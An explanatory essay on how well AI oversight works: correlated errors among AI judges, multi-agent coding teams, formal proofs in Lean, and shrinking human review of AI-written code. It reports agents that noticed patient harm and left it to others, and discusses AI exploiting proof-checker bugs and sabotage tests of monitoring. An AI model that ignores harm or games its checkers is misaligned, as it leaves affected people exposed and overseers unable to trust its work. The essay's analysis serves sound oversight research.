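Random guessing is a weak baseline because a good multiple-choice question has at least one tempting wrong answer, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake.

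Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

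Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of the questions, because both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 95 per cent, CAPA is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. A score of 0 means independence, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

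Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is because more accurate models are also more similar to good judges, but the link remained significant for every judge after allowing for accuracy. For instance, one Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

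Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If this continues, checking one strong model with another will become less useful as people rely on it more. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the pattern, because accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

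More recent models show the problem too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with a trusted answer. They summarised each group of judges by the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this is

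n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones. On a set of 400 comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weaker models with downloadable weights | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 leading models from different companies | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
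| 6 leading models, including those 3 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) had an error correlation of 0.56 and made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to form a group of six doubled the independent information, but a vote among the three strong models alone was still the most accurate. Adding a more independent checker therefore does not always improve accuracy, because a checker that is often wrong adds many mistakes of its own.

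Choosing a judge from another model family also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

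Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They showed models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. Like differencing, this tests only consistency, so it does not detect the shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

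The causes of these shared errors are still unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not distinguish between them.

### Teams of AI agents that review one another

A second checker can fail to help because it shares the first one's errors, but also because each member of a team may leave the checking to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

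The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 each, those treatments alone would bring the average to $1,080 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing cases and going over budget.

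Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points lower for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. A coder could not finish a task until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and telling reviewers to test the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

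The teams' working habits explain much of the gap. Each coder wrote one part of the program, so teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed cases, or to fix the ones they noticed. Some agents saw the harm and said that another agent should deal with it. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. This analysis did not cover the teams that used review, but a reviewer could presumably also approve one part without considering the whole.

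In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. It also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

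These results call for caution because all the models were Claude models. The two goals also conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice about cost. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The safety lead made sure that somebody looked for problems, but it ran on the same model as everyone else, so it could not add knowledge that the model lacked.

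### What a partly dependent check is worth

A check can be far from independent and still catch most errors. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, when one version failed, a second version chosen at random also failed about 1 time in 54. Comparing the two would have exposed about 98 per cent of the first version's failures. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that a vote among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 17-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

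This difference matters most when a system must be extremely reliable. American aviation rules allowed critical systems on airliners no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at this level of reliability. Engineers who multiply the failure rates of two versions may therefore claim far more safety than they have evidence for.

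AI judges make mistakes much more often than Knight and Leveson's programs did, and they share more of them. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for this case. If two judges have error rates p and q and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

As in Eckhardt and Lee's result, the first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 8 per cent of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, figures close to those for the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Both judges are wrong in about 4.8 per cent of cases, so the second exposes only about 40 per cent of the first one's errors. It would expose 92 per cent if the errors were independent.

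Comparing the two judges can still save people a lot of work. The judges disagree in about 6.5 per cent of cases, and a person who examined only those cases would find about 40 per cent of the first judge's errors. Examining the same number of cases at random would find about 6.5 per cent of those errors.

A different kind of check can find more errors than repeating the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews of the same type found 42.7 per cent of the errors planted in a set of documents and code, while one review of that type and one by another model together found 56.7 per cent. The reviewers also differed in capability, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from using a different model.

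Agreement between two such judges is weak evidence that an answer is right. It reduces the chance of error from 8 per cent to about 5 per cent, whereas the chance would fall below 1 per cent if the judges' errors were independent. To find out which mistakes judges share, Hossain and colleagues recommend testing them on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which somebody still has to establish without relying on the judges.

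## Proof in place of recomputation: the Pentium flaw and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1994 a mathematician in Virginia found that Intel's new Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. The fault affected only about one random division in nine billion, and Intel had not caught it before selling the chip. Chip makers then began to prove their arithmetic circuits correct, because a proof can cover every possible input without anyone running them all. By 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs millions of lines long, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians were relying on proofs that nobody had read.

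### The table inside the Pentium

The Pentium did long division much as a person does, but in base 4. At each step it selected the next digit of the answer from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracted that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by 4. To select the digit quickly, it used the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the digit in a table built into the chip.

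Five table entries that should have been 2 were 0. Intel said a faulty script had left them out when its engineers copied the table into the circuit design. Ken Shirriff, who studied the chip's circuits under a microscope in 2024, counted 16 missing entries, only five of which could cause a division error. He thought they were missing because of a mathematical mistake about where the table should end.

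The chip could recover from some imperfect choices, because later digits could make up the difference. But in base 4, with no digit above 2, everything after the current digit can add at most

2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3.

The remainder at the faulty entries was close to 8/3 of the divisor. Subtracting twice the divisor would have left about 2/3 of it, the most that the later digits could make up. The chip subtracted nothing, so its answer was too small.

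The engineer Tim Coe found an example that anyone with a Pentium could try. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.333820449, but a flawed chip gave 1.333739069. Multiplying that answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

### How Nicely found the fault

Thomas Nicely, who taught mathematics at Lynchburg College, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The work took billions of divisions on several personal computers, and in March 1994 he added a Pentium to them. In June he noticed a discrepancy in his results and spent about four months ruling out his own program, the compiler and the other parts of the computer.

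Comparing machines settled the matter. Computers with Intel's older 486 chip gave a different answer from the Pentium. Nicely traced the difference to the primes 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, and found that the Pentium got the reciprocal of the first one wrong after the eighth significant digit. Other Pentiums produced the same error. If he had repeated the calculation only on Pentiums, the results would have agreed, giving him no reason to suspect the chip.

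Intel's testers had also found the flaw by that summer. The company corrected the design for later chips but did not tell its customers. Nicely wrote to colleagues about the flaw at the end of October, and the news spread online. Intel then said the flaw was too rare to matter to most people and offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one.

Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once every 27,000 years. IBM, which stopped shipping Pentium computers in December, estimated once every 24 days. Intel had assumed about 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers. IBM assumed about 4.2 million a day, with one error in every 100 million divisions, arguing that the numbers people use in spreadsheets are not random and hit the bad entries more often. IBM had a rival chip to sell, and its heavy spreadsheet user was far from typical. But it was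 right that an error rate for random numbers is a poor guide to the error rate for the numbers a particular customer will use.

On December 20 Intel agreed to replace any flawed chip on request. The following month it put the cost at $475 million.

### Proving a circuit correct

More testing would not have reliably caught the flaw. A billion random divisions would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of hitting it, and testing every possible division was impossible. Even ignoring signs and exponents, there are 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, pairs of ordinary double-precision numbers. At a billion divisions a second, testing them all would take more than 600 trillion years.

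A proof avoids this by showing that no step can go wrong. Suppose a step begins with a remainder, positive or negative, whose size is at most 8/3 of the divisor. If the table supplies a digit that reduces that size to at most 2/3 of the divisor, multiplying by 4 gives at most 8/3 again, so the next step begins within the same limit. It is then enough to check that every entry the chip can reach in the 2,048-place table supplies such a digit for all the remainders and divisors that lead to it. The five bad entries fail this check because a digit of 0 leaves the remainder near 8/3 of the divisor. A full proof also has to cover rounding and special cases such as division by zero.

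Chip makers took up such methods within a year or so. In 1995 J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved that the division program in a processor from AMD, Intel's competitor, was correct, and had a computer check the proof. Intel built its own formal verification teams. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that proof had largely replaced simulated test runs for the part of the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic.

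Such a proof covers every input, but it is about a description of the circuit. It assumes that the description matches the manufactured chip, and it can't rule out a speck of dust on the silicon or a worn-out transistor. It also assumes that the engineers correctly translated the standard for computer arithmetic into logic, and that the program checking the proof never accepts a proof of something false. A proof about the divider also leaves the rest of the processor unchecked.

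### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians have used the same kind of software to prove theorems. Thomas Hales led a project that used it to prove the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. He writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had written in 11 days.

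On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly ½. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years.

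People certified it in a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers and experts who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared both the statement and the proof correct. They had looked into four questions:

| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement of the hypothesis right? | Relied on Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
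| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Compared the two with two independent tools |
| Is the proof valid? | Ran the exported proof through Lean's own checker and several others |

Two mathematicians published detailed records of their checks. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had most of his results within hours of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled, and that one separately written checker accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one construction in it, although a newer version of one of them accepted it. A third checker hit its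 limit on the number of steps in five files and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these problems was a rejection of the proof, but a person needed enough knowledge of the checkers to recognize that.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran similar checks on servers at the University of Waterloo, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports no errors. His checks also confirmed four related theorems in the release, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that resemble the zeta function. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

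On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and there is a 300,000-line edition for people who want to read it. Rubinstein checked the short edition the next day. Lean's comparison tool confirmed that it proved exactly the required statements, and six checkers accepted it after five hours. He could not run the tool on his servers in a sandbox, which stops untrusted code from interfering with anything else, but Sutherland ran it in one and got the same result.

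### Trusting a proof nobody has read

A proof can be very hard to find but is routine to check. For example, anybody can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97, whether the two factors came from a mathematician, a program or a lucky guess.

Lean applies this to whole proofs. An author writes the argument in fairly large steps, and Lean expands each one into a long chain of elementary steps. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks every elementary step against fixed rules of logic. If an author such as Claude makes a mistake, or the software that expands the steps does, the chain contains an invalid step and the kernel rejects it. People therefore have to trust the kernel, the assumptions it starts from and their own reading of the theorem, but not Claude or most of Lean.

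That reading is harder than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A false statement has no valid proof, so an attempt to prove it would fail. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof passes every check. Xena found a similar problem in a collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered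 the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the release, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Mathlib already included the statement of the original hypothesis, written before anyone had a proof to fit it to. Sutherland also confirmed that his Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, since a doctored copy could have changed the meaning of the terms in the statement.

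The statements about L-functions were new and needed closer reading. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that "strictly" is necessary because some L-functions have a column of zeros with a real part of exactly 0. One example is zeta multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, which is zero when s is about 9.06i. Changing a "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" would have made the theorem false.

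Other theorems take far more reading. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, most of them in a library written by AI. The blog's author had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and thought the best evidence for those definitions was that the proof had worked.

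People must also check the axioms, the statements a proof assumes without proving them. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis to a library as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and Lean would compile the result. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. All five of Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an item from any non-empty collection, and one lets related items count as equal after a proof has grouped them together.

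### Why several checkers are better than one

The kernel is software and has had bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that people had found very few serious ones for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Some people also worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit a kernel bug instead if that was easier. Breitner had never seen one try this unless asked to. Still, an AI system could deliberately search for a kernel bug, whereas Pentium owners came across the missing entries only by accident.

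Running the proof through separately written checkers makes this harder, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. The experiments with separately written programs are a reason not to multiply the checkers' failure rates together, since programmers tend to go wrong in the same places. So it matters how the checkers differ. Lean's developers now distribute four alongside the official one, as its creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026):

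| Checker | How it differs from the official kernel |
|---|---|
| nanoda | Written separately, in the language Rust |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, but closely follows the official kernel's method |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it is consistent |
| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method |

Con-leche removes the most worrying kind of shared error, a flaw in Lean's logic that every faithful checker would reproduce. Its proof shows that whatever it accepts makes sense in ordinary set theory, if set theory is consistent. The proof does not cover the compiler that builds con-leche. Con-ron uses a different compiler, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

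Claude was involved in more of this than is ideal. It helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it also wrote con-leche and the proof behind it, under Breitner's close supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so those two are not fully independent either. I don't want to make too much of the overlap,

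 because other people had written nanoda and lean4lean before any of this, and anybody can download the exported proof and repeat the checks.

Repeating them does take a powerful computer. Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of memory. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a larger one. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis were more independent in this respect because they ran on universities' servers.

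### The dispute over understanding

Two months before Alpöge's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major open problems but argues that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be a good proxy because people could seldom solve one without new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A company that announces solution after solution can skip this process, and the signatories feared that nobody would do the slow work of absorbing the ideas.

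Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. This is a fair point, although Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism. But different people had understood different parts of that proof as they wrote it. When Alpöge released his proof, it contained long stretches that perhaps nobody had understood, and he said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

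Early attempts to explain the proof suggest that much work remains. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, and by November 22 it was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves all thirteen, so nobody doubts the conclusion, but a reader of the guide can't yet follow the whole argument.

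Sernau's shorter version should help, and its appearance within five days is also slight evidence against the medallists' fears. Once a proof has passed the kernel, people and AI systems can cut and rearrange it freely, because the kernel will reject any version that no longer proves the theorem. Whether they will do so depends partly on rewards. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes that universities give a compelling explanation the kind of credit they have given to new proofs.

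### Where proof runs out

Some researchers see formal proof as a method of scalable oversight. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people feel overwhelmed by AI output because they imagine reading all of it. With a formal proof, they need to read only the statement being proved, which can be short even when the argument is very long.

Most AI output comes with no formal statement to prove. Nobody can write down in logic what makes a summary fair or a legal memo sound, and a request for a website that is easier to use doesn't define "easier" precisely enough for anyone to prove that the result meets it. Even for ordinary software, people rarely write out exactly what a program should do.

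Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing a separate specification for each program. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned such tests into proofs. For example, it proved that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Random testing could not establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes.

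In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are far too long to read. Smith (2026) gives their length in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. By comparison, a well-known earlier project to verify the core of one operating system took 20 person-years.

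The project could cover so many libraries because "no memory errors" means much the same thing for all of them. That standard doesn't cover whether a library does its job, so one that turned every photograph upside down could pass. To rule that out, somebody would have to specify what the library should do with a photograph, and then write a specification for each of the other 122.

The proofs also apply to particular compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But Anthropic's example is for RISC-V chips, and its proof does not cover the same library compiled for the x86 chips in most desktop computers and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably harder to model. Nevertheless, in October 2026 the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof covering everything a complete x86 program does when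 it runs under Linux.

AI systems can write specifications too. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude translate one of Anthropic's software kits into formal logic, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such an exercise does not show that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise verification takes. Still, if Claude misunderstands what the software is for, it can write that misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that the code meets the specification.

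## AI-written code at the leading laboratories: more output than people review

Most code has no formal specification, so the usual check is still code review, in which another programmer reads a change before it goes into use. By 2026, AI systems at the leading laboratories were writing far more code than staff could read closely.

### How much code AI writes

In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. With a 45-fold increase, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would contribute 4,500, and a colleague who could read 1,000 lines a day would need four and a half days to read them.

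Other companies report similar shares. Bodkin and colleagues cite figures of 75 per cent for new code at Google and 80 per cent for code at OpenAI. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because each company decides what to count. Google's figure is for code that AI generated and engineers approved, but approval doesn't show how closely the engineers read it.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, since a program can be needlessly long. Anthropic has published another measure, based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises it, corrects it and approves the result. Anthropic had its own models do the rating, so the measurement is not independent.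 Bodkin and colleagues also point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding the result.

Some laboratory staff admit to losing track of their work or barely reading the code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues collected these few remarks to make a case, so the remarks can't show how common the experience is.

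### The arithmetic of limited review

The economist Li Gan has a simple formula for what happens when output grows faster than the time available to check it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides checking into a part that machines can do, however much output there is, and a part that needs people:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG).

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do, G is the number of outputs, κ is the human time each output needs, and V is the human time available. If people have time to spare, the checked share is 1.

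Suppose machines can do 20 per cent of the checking and people can cover half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If output doubles and the staff does not, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40 per cent. The number of unchecked outputs grows much faster than output does:

| Outputs | Share of the human part that people can cover | Checked share | Unchecked outputs |
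|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 60% | 40 |
| 200 | 1/4 | 40% | 120 |
| 400 | 1/8 | 30% | 280 |
| 4,500 | 1/90 | 21% | 3,560 |

The last row shows a 45-fold increase with no extra staff. By then machines are doing nearly all the checking that still gets done.

Better tools can offset some of this. After the first doubling, a laboratory could bring the checked share back to 60 per cent by raising the machines' share of the checking from 20 to about 47 per cent. If machines can do all the checking, the checked share stays at 100 per cent however much output there is. This is roughly the case for Lean proofs, once people have agreed on the statement to be proved.

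Hiring more reviewers also helps, but not for long if output keeps compounding. Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that when the work to review grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. If the work doubled every year, the same hiring would delay it by one year. Slowing the growth is more effective, because every later year then adds less work.

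Naito was thinking of patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can submit work and the reviewers can't control how much arrives. An AI laboratory decides how many agents to run, so it could produce less code. Its difficulty is that competitors might not do the same.

Gan's formula treats each output as either checked or unchecked. In practice, people who are short of time may look at everything less carefully. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gan found that the number of reviews had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews had become shorter since 2022, and reviewers had become less confident in them. Naito cites research which found that when promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

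### Fewer comments per line

No leading laboratory has published figures on how well its staff understand AI-written code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source projects, whose reviews are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 GitHub projects from 224 organisations. The projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 changes in each quarter.

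By the last quarter, 17 per cent of submitted changes carried traces of AI use, such as the label that Claude Code adds to its work. This is a minimum, because some tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

Bodkin and colleagues counted a change as reviewed if somebody other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For reviewed changes, they also counted the comments that people had attached to particular lines:

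| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From accounts with 300 or more accepted changes in a quarter | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

So people still reviewed most ordinary changes, but they wrote fewer than half as many comments per line. Longer changes account for much of the drop. In the first row, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1.

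In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44 per cent of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026, so most of the drop to 20 per cent comes from projects that were not active throughout. The fall in comments per line is better supported, because it also appears in those 332 projects.

Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments because programmers are submitting cleaner code or using AI to find problems before anyone else sees the change, not because reviewers are paying less attention. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which a sensible reviewer would skip. But earlier research has found that programs tend to have fewer defects after release when more people review them, so a sustained fall in comments is a reason to investigate.

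Reviewers at the laboratories may be under more or less strain than reviewers on these projects. The laboratories have a far higher share of AI-written code, which should increase the strain, but they can pay people to review it, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

### AI as the reviewer

OpenAI has an AI system automatically review every internal code change. Anthropic is moving the same way. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Claude Code wrote that Anthropic had reached the third step in his guide to adopting AI, where automatic reviews are part of the safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes among its "blocking interventions", along with measures such as running agents in a sandbox.

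An AI reviewer can read every change, so it could raise the checked share in Gan's formula to 100 per cent. But the formula doesn't measure how many errors a check finds. If errors are spread evenly, a reviewer that reads all the code and catches half the errors leaves as many errors as a perfect reviewer that reads half the code. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, since models' errors are correlated.

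The number of problems an AI reviewer finds can show that it is useful, but estimating how many it misses requires knowing where the errors are. One way is to plant them, as in the test described earlier, where even two reviews of different types together missed about 43 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues describe two other methods, proposed by Chan and others. In the first, a laboratory directs an AI system to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its normal oversight catches the sabotage. In the second, the laboratory looks back at defects discovered later and records how much human and automated review each had received. This is slower and covers only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

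Adding a person to an AI reviewer does not always improve the result. In a 2024 study, CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to criticise AI-written code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Research at Google DeepMind on how to divide checking between people and AI mentions the study but had more encouraging results.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

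Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged every sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with that answer. 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without AI help.

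The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average individual rating and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority vote.

Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest:

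| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. But as people improved with practice, this evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate.

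These figures also show a weakness in sending people only the doubtful cases. The AI made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 were in high-confidence sentences, which no person saw. With the best form of help, about 167 mistakes remained in the whole set, and those 125 made up roughly three quarters of them. Having people check a random sample of the high-confidence answers would at least show how common such mistakes are.

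The result may not carry over to code. A sentence can usually be checked against a few sources, while a change to a large program can cause problems in code its reviewer never looked at. The raters were not experts in fact-checking, and experienced programmers might contribute more than they did. But the method works only if people are better than the AI on some identifiable set of cases, and a laboratory would have to find out whether such a set exists in code review.

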